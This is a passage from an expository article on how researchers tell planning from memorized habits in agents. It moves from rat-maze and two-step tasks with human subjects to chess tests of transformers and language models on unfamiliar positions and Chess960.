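Like the earlier agent at the junction, a habit agent stores a value for each action, here 4 for left and 6 for right. Researchers call this learning model-free because the agent keeps no record of where its actions lead.

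A successor agent stores a successor representation, which is the number of times it expects to visit each place in the future. It keeps the rewards in a separate list. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits Peter Dayan with the formula for combining them:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to place s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there. The full version gives later visits less weight, which makes no difference in this maze. A left turn leads to one expected visit to A and none to B, so its value is 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4. The value of a right turn is 1 × 6 = 6.

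A planner stores only where each action leads and the reward at each place. It follows these links from the start every time it chooses, a method researchers call model-based.

The experimenters make one change, place the agent directly in the left or right room, and let it explore until it has learned what changed. They then return it to the start and record its first turn. The table shows what each agent calculates for left and right. Left is now the better turn in every case.

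| Change | Habit agent | Successor agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A now holds 10 pellets | 4 and 6: right | 10 and 6: left | 10 and 6: left |
| Box B now holds 10 pellets | 4 and 6: right | 4 and 6: right | 10 and 6: left |
| The exit to box C is blocked | 4 and 6: right | 4 and 6: right | 4 and 0: left |

The habit agent fails all three tests because it has not turned left or right at the start since the change. The successor agent passes the test with extra food in box A because it only has to update one reward. It fails with box B because its stored predictions are based on going to A from the left room, and it fails with the blocked exit because it still predicts that it will reach C.

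A habit agent could pass if it had time to replay its memories between the change and the test. Once it has learned that the left room leads to 10 pellets, replaying the step from the start to that room raises the value of turning left. This is called background planning. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates whether people do this too. Passing all three tests therefore doesn't show that an agent planned at the moment of choice, especially if it had time for replay beforehand.

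### Which changes people absorb

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers traditionally took success after a change in either rewards or routes as a sign of planning. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of change. They showed 58 people two sequences of three pictures, each sequence ending in a reward. Participants then saw only the later pictures, with either the rewards or the links between pictures swapped, before rating which opening picture they preferred.

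People changed their preferences more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of links, and more after either swap than in a control condition where nothing changed. They also took longer to answer after a swap of links. A habit agent would have failed after either swap, a planner would have done equally well after both, and a successor agent would have failed completely after a swap of links.

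One possible explanation is that people learn new rewards faster than new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a planner that does this in its simulations. Such a planner should adapt to the change to box B as easily as to the change to box A, since both involve only rewards. Momennejad and colleagues tested a change like the one to box B in a second experiment, where 88 people chose their own routes through a castle. Fewer participants switched their first choice after this change than after a simple change of reward, and about as few switched after a change of route. A mixture of successor representation and planning fit the results best, though replay could account for the planning part.

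### The two-step task

These experiments allow only one test after each change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that repeats the test on every trial. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, and option B does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

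Trials with a rare transition distinguish planners from habit agents. Suppose a participant values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins, which raises the value of blue to 0.6. For a planner, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner switches to B because B is more likely to lead to blue. A habit agent raises the value of A because A came before the win, so it chooses A again.

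| Last trial | Habit agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each. Reward made participants more likely to repeat a choice overall, which is consistent with habit, but the effect also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, which suggests planning. In a fitted model that combined both strategies, the median participant's choices reflected a 61% weight on stored values and 39% on planning.

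The task has two weaknesses as a test of planning. Only the payoffs change, so a successor agent can produce much the same pattern as a planner. Planning also brings almost no benefit, so a person who could plan might reasonably choose not to. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a habit agent won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also concludes that planning brings almost no benefit in this task.

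### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues simulated a simpler version in which planning helps more. Each first choice leads to its usual second screen 80% of the time, and each second screen has one option. One second screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap every 50 trials. A planner won on 64.9% of trials and a habit agent on 59.4%.

These changes created a new problem, because the ordinary habit agent now repeated choices in the same pattern as the planner. When its stored values strongly favour one option, that option is usually correct, and correct choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The agent tends to repeat its choice after these trials because it already preferred that option. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by including whether each choice was correct in their analysis.

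That correction does not help with more sophisticated habits. An agent can learn fixed rules to choose A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. By following these rules, it reproduces the planner's pattern without predicting where any action leads. An analysis that covers more past trials distinguishes this agent from a planner, because the agent's choice depends only on the most recent trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones.

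Another agent, which Akam and colleagues call latent-state, is harder to distinguish from a planner. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, "pink is better" or "blue is better", and uses all its recent wins and losses to estimate which. If it starts undecided, one win on pink raises the probability of "pink is better" to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. It then chooses A because A is its stored response to that condition. Although it only retrieves one of two stored responses, it won about as often as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to their choices, but they used simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, while people usually complete about 200.

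They doubt that this explains most of the results in people, who play few trials and learn the structure of the task beforehand. It may explain more after long practice. A demanding second task normally weakens the planner's pattern in people, but not after extensive training, as if a habit had replaced the calculation. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that animals did infer a hidden condition from where they found rewards.

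The objection applies more strongly to neural networks, which usually train for far longer than people do. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on many short rounds of a two-step task. Common transitions happened 75% of the time. In each round, one randomly chosen screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Although the training method was model-free, the network's choices matched the planner's pattern perfectly when the researchers froze its weights and tested it on new rounds.

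Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Akam's work allowed other interpretations. Their task suited a latent-state habit because every round had one of only two payoff arrangements. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and compared their choices, trial by trial, with those of a latent-state model and a planner. The latent-state model matched the choices and the planner did not, and further training moved the networks closer to the latent-state strategy. Choices that follow the planner's pattern are therefore weak evidence that a network trained on this task is planning.

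A better version of the task also swaps the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. The best response to a win on pink then changes with the transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design. A latent-state agent could still handle the swaps by storing responses to combinations of payoffs and transitions, but it would need a larger and more complicated set of responses.

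### Tests on artificial agents

For artificial agents, the closest equivalent to the maze test is Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). An agent first learns an environment with two goals, one of which gives a larger reward. The experimenters then reduce that reward below the smaller one and let the agent gather experience only near the changed goal. Finally, they freeze its learning and start it elsewhere to see whether it heads for the other goal.

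*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their environment, adapted poorly. Earlier work had found the same for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and searches with it. PlaNet and MuZero both work out consequences before acting, so an agent that fails the test may still be planning, but with an outdated model. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) traces part of the problem to old experiences that remain in the training data and contradict the new payoff. Deleting only the old experiences from the area that changed let agents adapt without forgetting the rest of the environment.

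Researchers have also given language models the two-step task as a written story. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) interprets GPT-3's choices as deliberate and model-based, and *CogBench* (2024) uses 20 rounds of the task per run to score how model-based different language models are. A language model has little time to form a habit in 20 rounds, but its training text may include descriptions of this well-known experiment. The choices alone also can't rule out the successor representation or the latent-state strategy.

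*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. It argues that performing the two-step task requires a way to learn from feedback, a way to evaluate actions using the transitions, and a memory that connects the first choice to the outcome. Predicting people's choices does not by itself show that Centaur has these components.

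Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can infer relationships that a text leaves unstated. They found that models store relationships mainly as links between pairs and combine them afterwards, and that altering the stored links changed the answers predictably. This is more like how the planner in the maze stores its routes than how the successor agent does. However, the tasks required models to reason about relationships, not to choose actions to earn rewards.

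Changing the payoffs throughout training may encourage planning. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, recurrent networks learned to move through environments whose rewards changed on every trial. The networks received information about the rewards only before they started moving, and training corrected only their next action. They still developed an explicit representation of the future and connections that reflected the environment's layout. The rewards could be arranged in too many ways for a small set of stored responses to be enough.

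### From two steps to a complex game

An experimenter could, for example, make a draw in chess worth more than a win without changing how the pieces move. A program that searches all the way to the end of the game could use the new payoffs immediately. AlphaZero would adapt only partly, because most lines in its search stop at unfinished positions, where its value function still reflects the old payoffs. Its policy network would also keep steering the search towards moves that were good under the old payoffs.

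The test works even less well on a policy network playing alone. If the network receives only the board as input, it has no way to learn about the new payoffs without retraining. It will keep trying to win whether it retrieves attacks from memory or calculates them internally, so its failure to adjust doesn't show which it does. The test is informative only when the agent can learn about the change and still has to work out the consequences.

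Even then, success in a two-step task is weak evidence of an ability to make long plans. The task has two first choices, two screens and two options on each screen, so there are only eight possible paths. In a chess position with 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 810,000 lines just four moves long. A player has to decide which lines to follow, keep track of the changing board and judge unfinished positions, and an agent could handle the eight paths perfectly without being able to do any of this.

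To measure how far ahead an agent plans, an experimenter could move the change further and further from the first choice and find the distance at which the agent stops adjusting. Blocked routes are better for this than changed rewards, because an agent that uses a successor representation can adjust to a new reward at any distance without looking ahead.

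## Sorting test positions by how familiar they are

Researchers can't tell a policy network about a new payoff if it sees only the board, but they can choose which boards to show it. They estimate how far each test position is from the network's training data, then measure how quickly the network's moves get worse as that distance grows. An agent that retrieves stored responses should get worse faster than one that works out the consequences of its moves.

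A test position can be close to the training data in several ways. Exact overlap means that the same position occurs in the data. Structural similarity means that a training position shares features such as pawn structure or king placement. A shared tactical theme means that a training position contains the same tactical idea, such as the back-rank mate, in which a rook or queen checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pawns. Two positions can share a theme even if they have almost no pieces on the same squares.

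Anyone with access to the training data can count exact overlaps. Structural similarity is harder to measure because it requires deciding which features matter, and sorting by theme requires labels, such as those Lichess attaches to its puzzles. Most tests remove only exact overlaps, so an agent can still use strategies it memorized from positions with similar structures or themes.

### Exact overlap in ChessBench

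Ruoss and colleagues called their dataset of annotated human games ChessBench. They removed duplicate positions and trained the network for only 2.67 passes through the data, so even the most common opening positions appeared only a few times in training. For testing, they took about 62,000 positions from 1,000 games played in a different month. Of these, 14.7% were also in the training set, mostly from the first few turns of a game. Ruoss and colleagues left them in so that the test set would still resemble ordinary play.

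The overlap was much smaller for the 10,000 puzzles, where 1.33% of the starting positions had occurred in training. Exact overlap explains almost none of the network's success on them. Even if it solved all 133 of those puzzles from memory, it still solved 9,407 of the other 9,867, or 95.3%, compared with 95.4% for the whole set.

Comparing a network's errors on training and test data can also reveal memorization, because a network that has memorized its training data makes fewer errors on it than on new data. Ruoss and colleagues found this gap when they trained networks of 7 million parameters or more on only 10,000 games. The gap disappeared with larger datasets, and their largest networks showed no sign of it.

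### How much the network could store

A storage calculation can show whether a network has room for a table of its training positions. ChessBench contains 527.6 million positions with a best move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and picking out one of 30 equally likely moves takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. A table of best moves would therefore need

527.6 million × 4.9 ≈ 2.6 billion bits.

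In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a network can hold by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They increased the number of strings until the amount each model stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 270 million parameters can store 972 million bits, or about 38% of the table.

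Other estimates of storage capacity are even lower. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used artificial facts to estimate a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which would be enough to store 21% of the table. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers memorizing random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would be enough for 8%.

None of these figures is a hard limit. Morris and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. They also measured it only on networks with at most 20 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the whole network takes up 8.6 billion bits of memory, more than the table needs. But to hold the table, the network would have to store 9.6 bits per parameter, over twice the highest of the three estimates.

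The network's actual training data would take up far more space. It consists of 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances, each in one of 128 classes. Storing them as unrelated facts would take 7 bits each, or 107 billion bits in total, which would not fit even if the network used all 32 bits of every parameter.

However, the calculation assumes that nothing about a position helps to predict its best move. If rules of thumb, such as recapturing a lost piece or moving one that is under attack, always narrowed the choice to three moves, each position would need only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The whole table would then take about 840 million bits and fit in the network. A strategy library could be even smaller. A library of a million types of situation, with 300 bits to describe each one and its response, would take up less than a third of the network's capacity.

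The calculation therefore rules out a verbatim table but not a compressed strategy library. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized examples until their capacity was full and then began to learn general patterns. ChessBench is large enough to push a network well past that point, but the network could then be learning patterns, a method of calculation or both.

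### From book openings to scattered pieces

Companies rarely publish the training data of their language models, so outsiders can't count overlaps. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got around this by constructing positions that almost any training set would make more or less familiar. They used 500 positions of each kind:

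- Book positions have occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Random-play positions arise after 20 random legal moves from the normal starting position and do not appear in the database.
- Scattered positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Pleiss and colleagues call the scattered positions out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the models trained on, in this case in the arrangement of the pieces.

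Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move without using tools. Stockfish then calculated how much worse the chosen move was than the best one, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Pleiss and colleagues capped this loss at 1,000 and assigned 1,000 to every illegal move. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in autumn 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. They ran each model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, and also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

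The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT figures are for moves written as a pair of squares, and the other two rows are for moves written in standard chess notation.

| Model | Book | Random play | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
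| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Claude's share of illegal moves on scattered positions is partly an artefact of a length limit, which cut short 200 of its 500 answers. Without those answers, the share falls to 54.3%.

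For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues also tested a player that chose legal moves at random, and Leela Chess Zero with two seconds per move. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models did worse than the random player in every type of position, except that GPT-5 did better in book positions. One reason is that the models were penalized for illegal moves, which the random player never made. With illegal moves excluded, GPT-5's loss in book positions was about a quarter of the random player's, but none of these models beat the random player in scattered positions. Leela's average loss was 3.9 centipawns in book positions and 53.7 in scattered ones.

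Newer GPT models improved mainly in familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss in standard notation fell by 69.9% in book positions, 10.8% in random-play positions and 5.7% in scattered ones.

### What extra reasoning added

Moderate reasoning helped GPT-5 with every kind of position. The last column shows the fall in loss per thousand tokens used, where a token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long.

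| Positions | Average tokens | Fall in loss | Fall per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3,426 | 77.2% | 22.5% |
| Random play | 11,800 | 85.3% | 7.2% |
| Scattered | 16,953 | 64.7% | 3.8% |

Pleiss and colleagues conclude from the last column that this kind of reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. But the loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play in the random-play positions would have scored only 8.5% per 1,000 tokens. Any position that takes many tokens to work out scores low on this measure, whether or not the model is planning.

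The results for random-play positions suggest the opposite. These positions do not appear in the master database, yet GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in them, and its average loss was less than a pawn. A table of known positions could not produce this result. A strategy library might, but it is not obvious why a model that only retrieves would gain so much from extra text. Varying the amount of computation directly is a better way to investigate this.

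Stronger models have appeared since these tests. In November 2026, the online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rated GPT-5 with minimal reasoning at 201, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, though the last rating is based on only 13 games. Both newer models played a legal move at the first attempt more than 99% of the time. Most full games soon leave the known openings, so these models handle many new positions. But the leaderboard does not sort positions by familiarity, and ordinary games do not produce positions with scattered pieces.

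### Puzzles that share a theme

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, varied the training data instead of the test. His KinGPT is a small language model, with 25 million parameters, trained only on chess positions paired with their best moves. Tang trained three versions and tested them on 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three turns. The puzzles contain 600 positions where the model must find a move.

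| Training data | Positions | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Games between versions of Stockfish | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

Tang removed the test positions from the puzzle training set, so exact overlap can't explain the high scores. At 3.6 bits per parameter, KinGPT can store 90 million bits, enough for a table of the best moves for all of its training positions, which needs about 66 million. The storage calculation therefore doesn't rule out memorization, and only the scores on the held-out test positions show that the network did more than look up answers.

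The test puzzles still shared their themes with the training puzzles. In a wider test of 20 themes, KinGPT found the first move in 91.3% of back-rank mates but only 48.1% of puzzles about trapping a piece. Back-rank mates look much alike, so they suit a library of memorized strategies, though they may also be easier. Knowing that a position is a puzzle is also a clue, because each puzzle has a decisive move, whereas the best move in an ordinary game is often a quiet one.

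Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT outscored models more than 100 times its size, so a good score does not require broad knowledge of chess. But the gap between 84.6% and 2.2% does not measure the effect of familiar themes, because the version trained on games saw about 245 times fewer positions. That version had hardly learned to play chess and failed to produce a legal move most of the time.

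A fair comparison would use equally large sets of puzzle and game positions and train each model until it reliably made legal moves. To test the effect of one theme, Tang could replace every back-rank mate in the training puzzles with other puzzles and measure how much the score on back-rank mates falls. Even then, a high score would not show how the network finds its moves, because training on puzzles could also teach it to look a few moves ahead.

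### When unfamiliar positions are also harder

A fall in move quality is evidence of retrieval only if the unfamiliar positions are no harder than the familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues' unfamiliar positions were harder. The player to move was in check in 54.0% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4% of the book positions and 3.4% of the random-play ones. Any move that leaves the king in check is illegal, and positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in scattered positions, depending on the model. When positions with a check were excluded, the share of GPT-4o's moves that were illegal still rose from 32.7% in random-play positions to 51.7% in scattered ones, so checks explain much of the increase but not all of it.

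Leela's results also suggest that the scattered positions were harder, since its loss was almost 14 times as high there as in book positions. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss was about 16 times as high. The actual losses are a better guide than this ratio, which Pleiss and colleagues define as the generalization gap. In scattered positions, Leela gave up about half a pawn per move, while GPT-5 gave up more than eight pawns, counting the penalty for illegal moves. By the ratio alone, a program that searches looks hardly better than a language model answering almost at once.

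Pleiss and colleagues tried to correct for difficulty by dividing each model's loss by the random player's loss. This adjusts for how much a bad move worsens the position, but not for how hard the good move is to find. Leela is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it learned from games in which such positions do not arise.

A simple program that searches to a fixed depth and only counts material would give a better measure of difficulty, because no position is more familiar to it than another. Researchers could find the depth at which it first chooses the best move in each position, then compare familiar and unfamiliar positions that need the same depth. Testing people on the same positions would also help. Pleiss and colleagues list the lack of human results as a limitation.

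### When scattered pieces change the task

Scattering the pieces also changes what good play requires. Knowledge of pawn structures and long-term plans becomes less useful, and most positions depend on immediate captures and checks. Pleiss and colleagues accept this because familiar patterns depend heavily on pawns. But an agent that looks ahead must still evaluate the positions it reaches at the end of each line. If its value function was trained on ordinary games, it may misjudge those positions even when it predicts the moves correctly.

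The remedy is to use rare positions that could still arise in a game, and to match them with familiar ones for material and number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues suggest this for future work. Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the starting back row, is a milder change than scattering pieces across the board.

Pleiss and colleagues regard illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. An agent that does not know which moves are possible can hardly predict where they lead. But an agent that makes an illegal move may have misread the board rather than failed to plan, since an unusual position is also an unusual line of text. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, found that language models' performance varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation.

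A network can play chess well without having learned which moves are legal. When Ruoss and colleagues let their network choose from every move that is possible on some chessboard, it chose a legal one in only 0.5% of test positions, because training had never taught it to rate illegal moves. The same kind of network plays at grandmaster level when a program supplies the legal moves. Leela also gets its legal moves from a program, so its lack of illegal moves is not a standard for judging a language model. Giving every model a list of legal moves, and describing the board in several formats, would separate problems with legality and board format from the choice of move.

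### When the network imitates weak players

A network trained to predict human moves may play badly in strange positions because it associates them with weak players and so predicts weak moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on the written records of 16 million human games. Each of 100 sampled games had left the training data within 20 moves, so the model was not simply repeating its training games. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, it scored 69.6% from the normal starting position but 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves.

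At least half of that drop occurred because the model was not using an ability it had, rather than because it failed to generalize. Karvonen had also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to tell strong players' games from weak players'. It classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as weak play. He then subtracted the network's average activity in weak games from its average activity in strong games and added the difference to its activity during play. The score after random openings rose to 43.2%, which recovered half of the drop.

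In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found the same in Maia-2, a network that predicts how a player of a given rating would move. They selected positions where it blundered when set to a low rating but chose the best move when set to a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every setting, so the network still represented the information it failed to use. Retraining only the final layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in the retraining.

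Researchers can check for imitation by setting the model to a high rating, altering its internal activations as Karvonen did, or retraining its last layer. If its play in unfamiliar positions recovers, the drop in quality did not come from a missing pattern. Imitation is less of a problem for networks trained on an engine's evaluations, such as Ruoss and colleagues', because they learned to estimate how good each move is rather than to predict what a person would play.

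### When familiar positions do not show recall

Good play in familiar positions is weak evidence of retrieval, because an agent that looks ahead should also play well in them. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which can correctly answer a sum from their training data by doing the addition. They also found that, with a large enough training set, models completed passages of text they had seen about as often as passages they had not, so producing a training example doesn't prove that a model memorized it.

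The most direct control is to train two otherwise identical copies of a network, one with a certain group of positions in its training data and one without. If both copies play those positions equally well, the network did not need to train on them. This is practical for a network the size of KinGPT but not for an outsider studying a commercial language model.

An easier control is to change one detail of a familiar position so that the usual response fails, as Saariluoma did with chess players. An agent that still plays the usual move is probably retrieving it. An agent that finds the new best move may have looked ahead, or its stored responses may be specific enough to cover the change. Retrieval becomes less likely if the agent succeeds across many small changes, including some that leave the best move the same, because it would need a separate stored response for each change that matters.

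## Changing the rules, the starting position or the whole game

Changing one detail of a familiar position leaves most of the game unchanged. Larger changes leave less that an agent could have memorized, and the largest replaces the whole game with one the agent has never encountered. The table lists these larger changes from smallest to largest, with the results to expect from a strategy library and from a planner that knows what has changed.

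| What changes | Example | Strategy library | Planner that knows of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Chess with a shuffled back row | Loses its openings, then recovers as familiar types of position return | Calculates as well as before, but may misjudge unfamiliar positions |
| Material | A side with three queens | Plays the response to the nearest type, which may not suit the extra pieces | Calculates captures and threats correctly, with the same risk of misjudgement |
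| Rules of movement | Bishops that move at most three squares | Plays moves that no longer work | Follows the new rule |
| Goal | The first player to lose every piece wins | Pursues the old goal | Pursues the new goal, but with a value function made for the old one |
| The whole game | A puzzle game without instructions | Has no stored type that fits, unless the game resembles an old one | Can plan only after learning the rules |

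A planner with an outdated model of the rules fails too. Suppose that bishops may now move only three squares. A planner that still uses the old rule may calculate that a bishop can cross the board to give checkmate, and then attempt the illegal move. An agent that had memorized the attack would make the same mistake. AlphaZero's search gets its rules from a program, so its developers could update the search by changing the rule in that program. As with changed payoffs, though, its value function would be out of date. A network whose only input is the board could not detect the change. Shuffled pieces and unusual material avoid this problem because the change is visible on the board.

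### Chess with a shuffled back row

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible arrangements. The goal and the way the pieces move stay the same, but memorized openings are almost useless.

Ruoss and colleagues tested the smallest of their three main chess networks, which has 9 million parameters, on Chess960. Playing against bots on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2054 in standard blitz (fast games) and 1539 in Chess960. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1539 would score about 5% against one rated 2054. Lichess rates each variant separately, so the true loss of strength may be larger or smaller. They conclude that Chess960 positions are too different from the training data for their networks to handle.

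The result is consistent with an agent that relies on stored patterns, but the experiment had no control. A program that searches with a learned value function might also play worse in Chess960, and Ruoss and colleagues did not test one on that variant. They also left out their two larger networks, which might have played better.

### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a much wider set of tests. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the ChessBench positions to name Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions, 0.43% of the data, arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the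 board and becomes another piece. The network therefore first saw positions of this kind in the tests.

The network could choose any move, legal or not. The table shows how often its move was legal, Stockfish's top move, or among Stockfish's top three. Each set has 1,000 positions, except the set of 959 Chess960 starting positions that differ from the standard one.

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
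|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

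The network followed the rules of movement almost everywhere. In the puzzles with unusual material, it made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which must stay where it is to shield its king from attack. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, so the network usually avoided this mistake too. Mészáros and colleagues take the results as evidence that the network learned the rules as separate parts that it can recombine, rather than a list of moves for known positions. An agent needs such knowledge to predict where moves lead, but a strategy library could also include it, because a rule about how knights move applies to any board.

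The quality of the moves varied much more. The network solved puzzles with unusual material nearly as well as familiar ones, finding every move of the solution in 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8%. In ordinary game positions with extra pieces, however, it agreed with Stockfish about half as often as in familiar ones. One reason for the contrast is that each puzzle has a single good move, while a player with three queens often has many winning moves, so a different choice from Stockfish's may be just as good. Measuring how much each move worsened the position, as Pleiss and colleagues did, would show whether the network was playing badly.

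The network's first moves in Chess960 look more like retrieval. In 695 of the 959 starting positions (72%), it pushed the pawn on c2 or d2 two squares, regardless of which pieces stood behind the pawns. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in 28% of the positions and spread its other choices widely. The network still matched Stockfish's top choice 22.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random choice among the roughly 12 reasonable first moves. Repeating the same pawn moves can account for some of that success, because they are often good.

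### Why the choice of opponent matters

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, 100 games against each. It scored 61% in standard chess, finishing third of the six players, but 36% in Chess960, finishing fifth. Illegal moves can't explain the fall, since 99.36% of its moves in Chess960 were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess.

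Poor opening play can't explain the network's disadvantage in Chess960 either. A much stronger version of Stockfish played the first ten turns of every game for both sides before the network took over. The disadvantage therefore lasted into the middle of the game, well after a player would have run out of memorized openings.

On Lichess, where its opponents were a mixture of people and bots, the same network seemed to lose nothing.

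| | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 |
| Share of Lichess players with a lower rating | 48.5% | 42.9% |
| Games played | 100 | 100 |
| Share of games against people | 14% | 57% |
| Average rating of opponents | 1572 | 2041 |
| Wins, draws and losses | 24%, 41%, 35% | 23%, 14%, 63% |

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how the opponents play. Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both variants, while people rely on patterns and memorized openings, which help them less in Chess960. A rating measures strength relative to opponents, so it doesn't change if both sides get worse by the same amount.

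For example, suppose the network and a human opponent are equally strong in standard chess, and each plays 200 Elo points worse in Chess960, which is about the advantage Bilalić and colleagues' experts had in their own openings. The network still scores 50% against the person, so its rating stays the same. But a search program that was equally strong in standard chess loses no strength in Chess960, so the network's expected score against it falls from 50% to 24%. Ruoss and colleagues found a fall of over 500 points, which is consistent with this because their network played bots in both variants.

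The explanation is plausible, but the Lichess games are a poor test of it, because the network played far more people in Chess960 than in standard chess and might do better against people in any variant. In standard chess, where players could still use memorized openings, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while bots play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they seldom play each other, and bots punish tactical mistakes more severely.

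The standard rating may also be too low. The network of Mészáros and colleagues receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It drew 41% of its standard games on Lichess and may have missed wins in some of them. To measure how much weaker the network is in Chess960, researchers would need to have the same people and bots play it in both variants. They should also measure how much worse each opponent's moves are in Chess960.

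### A horde of pawns and a different goal

Mészáros and colleagues used a chess variant called Horde, which changes the material and the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

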